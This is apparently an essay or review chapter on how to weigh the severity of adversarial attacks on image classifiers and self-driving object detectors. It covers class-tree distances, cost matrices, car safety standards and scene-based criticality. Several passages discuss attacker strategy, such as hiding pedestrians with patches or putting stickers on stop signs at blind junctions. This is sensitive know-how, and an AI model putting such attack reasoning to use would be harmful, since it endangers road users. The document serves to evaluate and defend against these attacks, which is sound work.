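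Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels attacks produce. They started with 19,025 photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and collected 289,244 adversarial images that an attack had built using one network and that also fooled another. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels for the unaltered photograph. One of those five was the correct label, so these errors fell within four of the 999 possible wrong classes for each photograph.

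Many of the errors also stayed within a family of similar classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |

The last column is the number of other classes in the group divided by 999. It shows that group size explains only a small part of the pattern. If the criterion didn't count errors within a group as successes, the attacks on dogs would lose about 85% of their successes, and the attacks on motor vehicles about half.

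Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications and doubt that they should count as adversarial successes. This is easy to accept for dog breeds, since ImageNet has 130 canine classes and a photograph of one terrier breed may need only a tiny change to be classified as another. But nobody chose these groups with driving in mind, so we can't tell from the vehicle figures how many of the errors would have been harmless on the road.

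Shamsabadi and colleagues scored the same attacks both ways. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and ran a range of attacks on 3,000 photographs. The table gives some of their results for ResNet50, a widely used classifier.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Wrong label from another group |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 40.5% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
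| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 40.6% |
| LL-FGSM | 85.0% | 52.6% |
| LL-BIM | 100% | 96.9% |

BIM and LL-BIM have indistinguishable success rates when any wrong label counts, but requiring the label to leave the group lowers BIM's rate by almost 60 points and LL-BIM's by only 3. The stricter criterion also reverses some rankings. DeepFool beats LL-FGSM by 13 points under the looser criterion but loses by 17 under the stricter one. These differences come mostly from how the attacks choose a wrong label. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the easiest label to reach usually belongs to a similar class. The two "LL" attacks target the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, which is seldom similar to the true one.

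So a low score under the group criterion may only mean that the attacker had no reason to aim for a more distant label. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed their own attack, FilterFool, to suppress every label in the true label's group, and it succeeded on at least 99.9% of images under both criteria. A tester who wants to know whether distant errors are possible has to run attacks designed to cause them.

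### Attacks that aim for distant labels

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, gave such errors a formal definition. An altered image is a "hierarchical adversarial example" if it meets four conditions:

- The classifier labelled the original image correctly.
- The alteration is too small to see, or in practice stays within a set limit.
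- The classifier labels the altered image wrongly.
- The wrong label belongs to a different coarse class from the true one.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example, and the fourth is the parent test.

They first measured how often a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), meets the fourth condition by accident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they used "vehicle" as one of the coarse classes, so calling a ship an aeroplane was still correct at the coarse level. When PGD attacked an ordinary network, 80.0% of the network's errors stayed within the correct coarse class, compared with about 50% by chance. On CIFAR-100, which has many more coarse classes, 36.8% did, compared with about 5% by chance.

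They then built a worst-case attack that tries each label outside the true coarse class in turn and succeeds if any of them works. They found that it measured a network's resistance to coarse errors more accurately than the standard attack did.

In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) measured how far the label moved as well as whether it left its group. They defined adversarial severity as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels, averaged over the misclassified images. Their test data, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level tree running from species through genus, family and order up to kingdom.

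They designed three attacks around this tree. The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) targets classes within a chosen height of the true one, and the Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) targets classes at or beyond that height. The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) is meant to make the network predict the wrong group, such as the wrong order for an animal, by comparing the scores of groups instead of species.

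LHA caused more errors, but mostly between similar species. NHA caused the most severe errors, on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels further up the tree than those from standard PGD, but it succeeded less often. This trade-off fits what Ozbulak and colleagues found, since an attacker who rules out similar classes also rules out the easiest targets. Surprisingly, two versions of LHA that ignored only the most distant classes reduced accuracy more than PGD did, although PGD could use every class and the differences were under 0.1 points.

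Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence, CHAT, that trains a network first on broad groups and then on progressively finer ones, using adversarial images at each stage. They report that CHAT raised accuracy under attack by 1.85 percentage points and lowered severity by 0.17 levels on average. They give separate accuracy gains of 1.45 points for LHA, 1.72 for GHA and 1.91 for NHA.

These gains are modest. In one comparison, under standard PGD, the defence raised accuracy from 11.07% to 12.15% and lowered severity from 3.25 to 3.01. With the defence, the network's typical error was still to confuse species from the same order but different families.

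### How extra mistakes can improve the average

Karthik and colleagues showed that severity per mistake can fall when a model makes more mistakes, as long as the extra ones are mild. The measure can therefore mislead anyone comparing attacks or defences.

Suppose a model makes m mistakes with a total severity of D, and a second model makes exactly the same mistakes plus n others with a total severity of d. The second model's average is (D + d) / (m + n). This is lower than the first model's average, D / m, whenever d / n is lower than D / m. Here is an example with 100 images:

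| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of height 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes of height 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Average severity per mistake | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Average severity per image | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Model B makes all of Model A's errors and 20 more, yet it looks much safer per mistake. Karthik and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over all images and counting correct answers as zero.

A network's average severity per mistake can be lower because it makes more mild mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained by Barz and Denzler's earlier method, which uses the class tree, on iNaturalist photographs without any attack. The tree-based network had a lower severity per mistake (2.11 against 2.43), but it misclassified 60% of the images, against 44% for the ordinary network. Its severity averaged over all images was therefore higher, at 1.27 against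 1.07. When Karthik and colleagues plotted the errors of several tree-based methods by height, they found that the methods had mainly added mild errors and hardly changed the number of severe ones.

The defence from Jeanneret and colleagues passes this check, at least in the comparison above. Multiplying severity by the error rate gives 2.89 levels per image for the undefended network and 2.64 for the defended one, so the improvement doesn't come from extra mild mistakes.

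Ma and colleagues found that a network's errors were about as likely to stay within the coarse class on altered images as on clean ones. Their conclusion that the standard attack is no better than an unaltered image at causing coarse errors is less secure. It is true per mistake, but the attack causes many more mistakes. If a network misclassifies 5 of 100 clean images and 95 of 100 attacked ones, and 80% of the errors stay in the coarse class both times, the attack raises the number of coarse errors from 1 to 19.

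The same flaw can make an attack look weaker than it is. An attack that mislabels ten pedestrians as stop signs has an average severity of 3 on the example tree. If it also mislabels twenty cars as trucks, its average drops to 1.67, even though the attack is no less harmful. Averaging over all attacked objects fixes this, but it still counts three errors of height 1 the same as one error of height 3. Reporting the number of errors at each height avoids both problems and takes little more space in a paper.

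### The parked car that became a bus

All of these studies concern image classifiers and date from 2019 to 2021. They are now mainly of historical interest, and their percentages aren't reliable estimates for current detectors.

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to apply the idea to a detector in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*. They attached one flat screen to the left side of a parked car and another to its back, and displayed adversarial patches that they changed according to the camera's position. They filmed the car from four metres away in an underground car park, moving the camera through a quarter circle, and ran YOLOv2 on the video with a confidence threshold of 0.5. They counted a frame as a success if the detector reported no car in it.

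While checking the results, they noticed that the detector had labelled the car "bus" or "truck" in some of the frames counted as successes. They considered this a weak success, because a self-driving car may behave the same way whether it detects a truck or a car. They therefore trained new patches to suppress all three labels, and counted a frame as a success only if the detector detected no car, bus or truck.

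They trained each set of patches with three different loss functions. One lowers the objectness score, so that the detector finds nothing there. Another lowers the probability of the unwanted class or classes, and the third lowers the product of the two.

| What the patches lower | Original patches, no "car" reported | New patches, no "car", "bus" or "truck" reported |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40% | 44.28% |
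| Class probability | 41.3% | 35.17% |
| Product of both | 80% | 72% |

The best result dropped by 8 points, so most of the attack's success doesn't seem to depend on near misses. But the two columns differ in both the patches and the criterion. Every frame without a car, bus or truck is also a frame without a car, so a stricter criterion can't raise the success rate on the same frames. The increase from 40% to 44.28% in the objectness row must therefore come from the new patches or the new filming. Isolating the effect of the criterion would require applying the stricter one to the original video, and Hoory and colleagues don't report that result.

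Sunlight also affected their results more than the criterion did. When they repeated the ordinary test outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the success rate of the best patches dropped from 80% to 23.2% because sunlight reflected off the screens. That drop is seven times the difference between the two columns.

With the new patches, the detector mostly labelled the car "cake", "boat", "person" or "traffic light". The stricter rule counts all of these as distant errors, but they could affect a driver very differently. A car that detects a person in front of it will probably drive more carefully than one that detects another car, while one that detects a cake may well ignore it.

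Whether a "boat" label on a car counts as a successful attack depends on how the classes are grouped. Hoory and colleagues chose their three related labels by hand. Their detector was trained on COCO, which has its own groups and puts boats, trains, aeroplanes and bicycles in the same "vehicle" group as cars. Under that grouping, the frames with a boat would have been failed attacks. COCO also puts stop signs and benches together in an "outdoor" group, so a detector that labels a stop sign as a bench would pass the parent test. The "person" group contains only one class, so every wrong label on a pedestrian falls outside the group, and the parent test can't distinguish between errors on the objects that matter most.

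The criteria described earlier from more recent detector studies, such as *DETOUR* and *CIS-BA*, still ignore the distance between labels.

### Near in meaning, far apart on the road

In the example tree, the labels for 30 km/h and 80 km/h signs are as close as two different labels can be. The signs look almost the same and belong to the same category. But a car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h could pass a school at 80 km/h. Its braking distance would be about seven times as long as at 30 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a tester counted only distant labels as successes, a system could misread every speed limit in the test and still appear perfectly robust.

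The opposite misreading, from 80 to 30, has the same semantic distance but creates a different kind of danger, because the car would slow down sharply and might be hit from behind. All three measures are symmetric, meaning the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but the danger often depends on the direction of the error. Labelling a pedestrian as a car may lead the vehicle to predict that the pedestrian will keep to a lane, while labelling a car as a pedestrian will more often lead to unnecessary caution.

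Distance on the tree may also matter little once the correct label is lost. Whether the detector labels a stop sign "bench" or "cake", the car's software receives no stop sign to respond to.

The papers often introduce their measures with examples from driving. Karthik and colleagues compare mistaking a car for a bus with mistaking it for a lamppost, and Ma and colleagues compare a pedestrian labelled as a car with a car labelled as a bus. In these examples the more distant error is also the more dangerous one. But the experiments in both papers used general image collections with no driving task, so they couldn't test whether distance predicts danger, and the speed limit signs show that it sometimes doesn't.

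### Errors without two labels

Measuring a distance in the tree requires two labels, but a vanishing attack leaves no predicted label and a fabrication attack has no true one. The tree therefore gives no distance for these errors, and a tester has to decide separately how to score them.

One option is to measure label distance only for objects that the detector still finds. Suppose an attack on 100 pedestrians hides 90 of them and makes the detector label the other 10 as cyclists. The average severity is then 1, the mildest possible, even though the detector misses most of the pedestrians.

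Another option is to add the "background" class that Nguyen and colleagues use for vanishing attacks and place it directly below the top of the tree. Every missed object is then at the maximum distance of 3, and the average in the example rises from 1 to 2.8. But missing a parked car on the far side of the road, or detecting a nonexistent traffic cone on the pavement, then counts as much as missing a pedestrian on a crossing. The stricter rule from Hoory and colleagues doesn't need a distance for missed objects, because it counts any frame with no detected car, bus or truck as a success, including a frame with no detections at all.

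The IoU threshold complicates this further, because it determines which errors have both a true and a predicted label. Suppose the detector puts a box labelled "cyclist" on a pedestrian with an IoU of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.3, the box matches the pedestrian, and the error is a mild mislabelling with a distance of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, it doesn't match, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the cyclist as a phantom. If misses and phantoms each get the maximum distance, raising the threshold turns one mild error into two severe ones, even though the detector's output is the same.

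### A crash in which the label kept changing

Semantic distance compares two labels at one moment, but a vehicle receives a stream of labels. A fatal crash that involved no attack shows why this can matter. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between these labels several times before classifying her as a bicycle. In the last two seconds, it switched to "other" and back to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Without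 that history, it repeatedly treated her as stationary when it labelled her "other", although she was walking steadily towards the vehicle's path.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to delay hard braking for another second. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, as she had been looking at her phone. The changing labels were therefore one of several failures.

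"Bicycle" is a reasonable label for someone pushing a bicycle, and a measure of semantic distance would treat it as a small error. The constant switching between labels did more damage than the distance between them. If the system had labelled her a bicycle from the start and kept that label, it would have had several seconds of movement to predict her path from. A criterion that scores each frame separately doesn't capture this. It could even rate an attack that makes the label flicker between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" as less severe than one that produces a steady "car", because the flickering label is correct half the time.

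A vehicle would be much less vulnerable to flickering labels if its tracker kept an object's history when the label changed. A tester who suspects that the tracker discards this history could record how often the label changes during an approach, as well as which labels appear.

### Grouping classes by how a driver should respond

Some of these objections concern the choice of tree more than the idea of distance. A tester doesn't have to use WordNet or a biological classification. Ma and colleagues note that users can create their own hierarchy to deal with sensitive errors, and their definition even allows a class to belong to more than one group. For driving, the tree could group classes by the response they require:

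- Traffic scene
  - Be ready to stop
    - For a person: pedestrian, cyclist
    - For a sign: stop, give way
  - Adjust speed
    - To the traffic ahead: car, bus, truck
    - To a low limit: 30 km/h
    - To a high limit: 80 km/h

Measuring height on this tree gives different distances for the same errors.

| True label → predicted label | Distance by meaning | Distance by response |
|---|---|---|
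| Car → truck | 1 | 1 |
| Stop → give way | 1 | 1 |
| 30 km/h → 80 km/h | 1 | 2 |
| Pedestrian → stop sign | 3 | 2 |
| Pedestrian → car | 2 | 3 |
| Stop → 80 km/h | 2 | 3 |

The new distances seem to reflect the danger better. Misreading the speed limit no longer counts as a small error, and the largest distances now belong to errors that leave the car unready to stop when it should be ready. Labelling a pedestrian as a stop sign counts as less serious than before, because a car that detects a stop sign at least brakes.

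A tree like this works better for scoring errors than for training a network to avoid them. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in their tree and trained networks on it, the networks became much worse at keeping their errors close to the true class. They warn that the structure of the data may limit how well a network can learn relationships designed for a particular application. For example, two speed limit signs look alike even if the tree places them far apart. A tester who only scores the detector's errors doesn't have this problem, because the tree plays no part in training.

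With any tree, reading 80 as 30 still gets the same score as reading 30 as 80, and labelling a car as a pedestrian still gets the maximum. The categories are also rough, because confusing a give-way sign with a stop sign is harmless at an open junction where the driver can see both ways but can be fatal at a blind one. A cost matrix can at least score an error and its reverse differently, because it gives each pair of true and predicted labels its own value.

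## How can each error be weighted by the harm it may cause?

A cost matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class that the detector may report. Each cell holds the penalty for that pair, which is zero when the two classes match. *Leveraging Class Hierarchies with Metric-Guided Prototype Learning* (Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu, 2020) sets each penalty to the number of steps between the two classes in a class tree. A tester can instead base the penalties on the harm that each error may cause.

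### Costs for missed and invented objects

A matrix designed for classifiers has no cell for a pedestrian that the detector misses or a car that it reports where there is none. Adding a "nothing" row and column solves this. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed such a table for driving, with plus signs instead of numbers. Missing a pedestrian gets four plus signs, missing a vehicle three, labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle two, and labelling a vehicle as a pedestrian one. Reporting a pedestrian or vehicle that isn't there also gets one.

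This matrix uses made-up numbers that follow the same order:

| True object | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as car | Reported as truck | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Truck | 5 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

The last column covers vanishing attacks, the last row covers fabrication, and the other cells cover mislabelling. The bottom right cell is empty because true negatives can't be counted.

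As with label distance, the result depends on the rule for matching boxes. Labelling a pedestrian as a car has a weight of 20 if the box matches, but 105 if it counts as a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected car.

### Average cost and worst cost

The average cost of an attack is

average cost = total cost of the errors / number of attacked objects

Failed attempts count as zero. For invented objects, it is simplest to average the cost per image and report it separately.

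If a detector makes accidental errors about as often on the road as in the test, the average harm of those errors predicts how much harm they will do. An attacker chooses which error to cause, so those frequencies no longer apply. Someone who wants a car to hit a pedestrian will look for a way to hide the pedestrian, however rarely the detector misses pedestrians by itself. The relevant figure for each object is then the harm of the worst error that the attacker can cause on it.

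Suppose a tester attacks ten pedestrians and counts any error as a success, with a harm weight of 20 for a pedestrian labeled as a car and 100 for one the detector misses. The detector labels eight as cars and misses two, so the average harm is (8 × 20 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 36. The tester then runs a second attack designed to hide people. It hides six, including the two missed before, and the other four are detected correctly, for an average of 60. An attacker with both methods can hide six pedestrians and turn the other four into cars. The worst-case average is therefore (6 × 100 + 4 × 20) / 10 = 68, nearly twice the first test's result.

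A tester could also report only the highest harm weight in the test, which is 100 here. But that figure would be the same even if the attack hid only one pedestrian in a thousand, so it means little without a success rate.

The worst harm found by running attacks is also only a lower limit, because a better attack might hide the other four pedestrians too. The worst-case attack from Ma and colleagues tries every label outside the true group, which brings the estimate for classifiers closer to the true worst case but can't guarantee reaching it. Ruling out a worse error requires a mathematical proof that no attack of a given kind can cause it.

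### How weighting can reverse a ranking

Attack A succeeds on 80 of 100 objects, and each success makes the detector label a car as a truck, an error with a harm weight of 1. Attack B succeeds on 10 of 100, but each success makes the detector miss a pedestrian, an error with a harm weight of 100.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, counting any error | 80% | 10% |
| Average cost | 80 × 1 / 100 = 0.8 | 10 × 100 / 100 = 10 |
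| Highest cost of one error | 1 | 100 |
| Attack success rate, counting only errors that cost 50 or more | 0% | 10% |

A leads by 8 to 1 when the tester counts errors, but B leads by 12.5 to 1 on average cost. A cost matrix can also provide an ordinary success criterion if the tester sets a minimum cost for an error to count, as in the last row.

People can disagree widely about whether 100 is the right weight and still agree about which attack is worse. B has the higher average whenever hiding a pedestrian is weighted more than 8 times as heavily as calling a car a truck, because A succeeds 8 times as often. With a weight of 10 instead of 100, B would still rank first, by 1.0 to 0.8.

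Other rankings are much more sensitive to the chosen costs. Suppose attack C makes the detector label 60 of 100 pedestrians as cars. With the matrix above, its average cost is 12, so it ranks above B, whose average cost is 10. The matrix treats hiding a pedestrian as 5 times as bad as mislabelling one. The two attacks would tie at a ratio of 6, and a tester who chose 7 would rank B above C. Publishing either ranking without disclosing this sensitivity would be misleading.

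### Zhang and Evans and the cost of what an attacker could do

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) added cost matrices to the training of image classifiers that resist attack. They argued that defences waste much of a network's capacity on preventing errors that no attacker would want to cause.

Their method builds on an earlier defence by Wong and Kolter. A classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. For each image and each wrong label, the method calculates the true label's guaranteed lead over the wrong one under any pixel change within a set limit. If this lead is positive, no such change can produce that wrong label. Otherwise, the image might be vulnerable, and the method counts the cost assigned to that error. The "robust cost" is the sum of these costs divided by the number of images whose class has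 any cost attached. Training penalises the network for each error the method can't rule out, and the penalty grows with the error's cost.

Their clearest comparison uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The errors are weighted loosely by what a cheque forger might want. Turning a digit into a larger one has a weight equal to the square of the difference, so changing a 1 into a 9 has a weight of 64 and changing an 8 into a 9 has a weight of 1. Turning a digit into a smaller one has a weight of 0.1. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range.

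| Training method | Errors on clean images | Average cost on clean images | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-sensitive, no defence | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Defence, all errors equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Defence, cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Ordinary cost-sensitive training reduced the average cost on clean images from 0.054 to 0.016, but its robust cost was 85.197, against 0.915 for the method from Zhang and Evans. A robust cost of 85.197 is the highest possible on this test. It is the total cost of every possible error, averaged over the test images, so the method couldn't rule out a single error. The undefended network has the same score. Most of the ninetyfold difference comes from training the network to resist attacks at all, since a defence that treats all errors equally already reaches 1.982. Compared with that defence,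 using the cost matrix roughly halves the robust cost, to 0.915.

The robust cost also differs from the harm that actual attacks cause. It counts every error that the method can't rule out, even if no attack would succeed, and it adds up the costs of all the wrong labels for an image, although an attacker can cause only one at a time. Counting only the wrong label with the highest cost for each image would lower the maximum from about 85 to about 29.

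The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and Evans set the cost of labelling a vehicle as an animal at ten times the cost of labelling it as another vehicle. The robust cost fell from 4.183 with the equal-cost defence to 3.095 with theirs. They describe both as toy datasets with no obvious cost matrix from a real security problem.

### Later work on classifiers and detectors

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made such guarantees practical for larger networks. Its classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and outputs the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the image can't overturn it. On CIFAR-10, with three costly errors weighted 1, 1 and 10, the classifier's robust cost was 2.39, against 2.78 for the older method. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, it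 was 0.93, against 1.70.

They also tested photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. Their training method reduced the robust cost to 1.17, from 1.41 for the best method that ignores costs. But the resulting classifier found only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, so a lower robust cost doesn't mean that the system is good enough to use.

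These guarantees cover small changes spread over the whole image. A patch changes a small area by as much as the attacker likes, so the guarantees offer little assurance against a sticker on a stop sign.

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, applied costs to detectors, though for ordinary errors without an attacker. They start from a simple total:

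total cost = cost of a miss × number of misses + cost of a false detection × number of false detections

They then let the user set a limit on one type of error, which avoids having to choose the two costs. These costs vary between applications and are hard to define. For example, the user might allow the system to lose at most 5% of its correct detections, and the software then discards as many false detections as it can within that limit. The same approach would work for attacks. A tester could require that no attack hides more than 1% of pedestrians, and set a separate limit for phantoms, without deciding how many phantoms are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

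### Asking the public for the weights

Cheng and colleagues set their plus signs by judgement, whereas Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public in *What Should AI See?*. In their online survey, 520 people gave 5,045 answers about objects highlighted in street photographs, rating how bad it would be if a car's software mistook each object for something else. The scale ran in powers of ten from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to 1,000,000. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it.

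The answers differed widely. On average, people outside the car put the cost of mistaking a human for drivable ground at about 324,000, roughly six times the passengers' figure of 55,000. Women put it at about 447,000 and men at about 40,000.

Chan and colleagues then used each group's matrix in a network that labels every pixel of an image. Such a network normally picks the most probable label, but with a cost matrix it picks the label with the lowest expected cost. For example, the network might give a pixel a 60% probability of being "street" and a 40% probability of being "dog". If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, "street" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and "dog" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the network picks "dog".

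They counted a person as overlooked if the network correctly labelled no more than half of that person's pixels.

| Source of the costs | People overlooked within 46.5 m (braking distance at 50 km/h) | People overlooked within 20.6 m (braking distance at 30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 745 | 90 |
| People outside the car | 607 | 82 |
| Women | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Passengers | 534 | 77 |

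Every group's weights did better than equal weights but produced more false alarms. With the passengers' weights, the share of pixels classified as human that were actually human fell from 88.2% to 85.0%.

The groups that gave the highest weights to overlooking people overlooked more of them. This happened because they had also given higher weights to the opposite error, mistaking something else for a person, and only the ratios between weights affect the result. Likewise, when scoring attacks, multiplying every weight by ten does not change any ranking, so a tester who wants missed pedestrians to count for more has to raise their weight relative to the other errors.

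The survey also helps compare attacks A and B. Its unit of cost is confusing a car with a bus, which is almost the same error as A's. Every group rated mistaking a human for drivable ground as tens of thousands of times worse, and B needs a ratio of only 8 to outrank A. I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers, though, because the answers probably depend on the scale. Chan and colleagues used a wide scale because the network barely responds to smaller differences in cost. One participant said that a scale from 1 to 10 would be easier, but the largest possible ratio on that scale is 10, so B could outrank A only narrowly.

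### What the safety standards for cars rate

Carmakers already rate harm under two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and uses three ratings:

| Rating | What it describes | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the failure could injure people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause that injury | E0 (incredibly rare) to E4 (common) |
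| Controllability | How easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm | C0 (easily) to C3 (hardly or not at all) |

Together, the ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from level A, the least strict, to level D. If no rating is zero, the level in the standard's table depends only on the sum of the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

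Severity is a reasonable starting point for a cost matrix, but the exposure rating doesn't suit attacks. Suppose a car misses a stop sign at a blind junction. The result could be fatal (S3) and nearly impossible to avoid (C3), but a car spends under 1% of its driving time at such junctions, which suggests E2. These ratings add up to 8, which is level B. The low exposure rating makes sense for a random fault, which would have to occur just as the car reached one of these junctions. An attacker can put a sticker on the stop sign at the blind junction, so the failure and the dangerous situation always occur together. With exposure at E4, the same failure would get level D.

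Controllability needs care too. A rating that relies on an alert driver doesn't apply to a car without one.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, assumes a deliberate attacker. It rates impact from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy, and bases the safety rating on the severity classes of ISO 26262. It replaces ISO 26262's exposure rating with a rating of the attack's feasibility, from very low to high. One of its methods for rating feasibility uses the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need.

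The feasibility of patch attacks is hard to rate. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to reproduce a published attack on a traffic sign classifier. Their version had a 75% success rate under simulated changes in viewing conditions, close to the published 78%, but only 55% under a different set of changes. The rate fell to between 7% and 18% when they combined slight errors in the patch's angle and colour with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective. They concluded that such attacks would take considerable resources on real roads, and noted that someone could also make a sign unreadable by simpler means.

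Those results concern one attack in 2023, and better tools could make a difficult attack easy within a few years. The harm from missing a stop sign at a blind junction will stay the same. It therefore seems better to base the weights on impact alone and report feasibility separately. Otherwise, an outdated feasibility rating could give a fatal error a low weight long after the attack has become practical.

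### Severity classes are not quantities

The severity classes of ISO 26262 rank injuries, but averaging the class numbers also assumes that S3 is three times as bad as S1, which the ranking doesn't establish. The plus signs from Cheng and colleagues have the same limitation. Suppose one attack makes the detector label 80 vehicles as pedestrians, with one plus sign each, and another hides 10 pedestrians, with four each. Adding up the plus signs gives the first attack the higher score, 80 to 40. If one plus sign instead stands for 1 unit of harm and four stand for 1,000, the second attack scores higher, 10,000 to 80, even though both conversions preserve the original order.

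Reporting the number of errors in each class avoids the conversion, and it sometimes settles the ranking anyway. Here are two attacks on the same 100 objects:

| | Attack D | Attack E |
|---|---|---|
| S3 errors | 2 | 1 |
| S2 or worse | 5 | 3 |
| S1 or worse | 10 | 9 |

D causes more errors at or above every level, so it has the higher weighted total under any weights that increase with severity. If D led in some rows and E in others, the ranking would depend on the weights, and the tester would have to justify them.

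Some metrics single out the worst class of error. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), which studies robots without an attacker, reports how many near misses and collisions the system predicts, alongside scores weighted by cost. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets one error decide the score. In its example, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false positives, but scores zero because it misses a cyclist whom the car could hit. The drawback is that the score doesn't distinguish this detector from one that misses ten such cyclists.

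### Choosing the weights before the test

Any choice of weights is a value judgement, including a plain success rate, which weights all errors equally. Writing the weights down at least lets others see and dispute them.

A more practical danger is that researchers choose weights that favour their own method. Attack C beats attack B if hiding a pedestrian is 5 times as bad as mislabelling one, but loses if it is 7 times as bad. Both ratios sound plausible, so researchers who have already seen the results could pick the one that favours their attack. Publishing the matrix before the test prevents this. Publishing the error count for every cell afterwards lets readers apply their own weights, and a sensitivity analysis can show the ratio at which each ranking changes.

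### The same error in different scenes

A cost matrix gives an error the same weight wherever it happens. The example matrix gives a weight of 5 to detecting a car that isn't there, which might be a fair average. Perhaps the error is harmless in 95 of 100 scenes, because the false car appears on a pavement or in an empty side street, and deserves a weight of 100 in the other five, where it makes the vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry. But an attacker who can choose the scene will choose one of those five, and the matrix then understates the harm by a factor of 20.

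A tester can partly fix this by giving each cell a low and a high weight and using the high one for attackers who control the location. For phantoms, the range would be 0 to 100, which is accurate but too wide to rank many attacks. Narrowing it requires information about the scene as well as the labels. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), for example, gives each object its own weight, so that missing a dangerous object lowers the detector's safety score more than missing a harmless one.

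## Which objects in a scene does it matter to miss or invent?

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss two pedestrians. One is stepping into the lane 15 metres ahead of the car, and the other is standing behind a wire fence 80 metres away. A cost matrix gives both errors the same weight, so a tester also needs to know where each person is and how they are moving relative to the car.

### Scoring objects by distance, path and time

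In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Andrea Ceccarelli and Leonardo Montecchi give every object a criticality between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object both keep their current speed and direction. From this they calculate how far away the object is now, how close to the car it will pass, and how long it will take to reach that closest point. Each of the three values becomes a score:

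score = 1 − (value / limit)², or 0 if the value is above the limit

The tester chooses the three limits: D for the distance now, R for the closest distance and T for the time. The scores then combine into one figure:

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − path score) × (1 − time score)

The result is 1 if any of the three scores is 1, and 0 only if all three are 0.

Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The first of the two pedestrians is 2 metres to the side of the car's centreline and walking towards it at 1 metre per second. The second is standing still, 6 metres to the side. The limits are D = 30 m, R = 20 m and T = 8 s, from one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's examples.

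| | Stepping into the lane | Behind the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 15.1 m | 80.2 m |
| Closest distance | 0.5 m | 6 m |
| Time to the closest point | 1.5 s | 8 s |
| Distance score | 0.75 | 0 |
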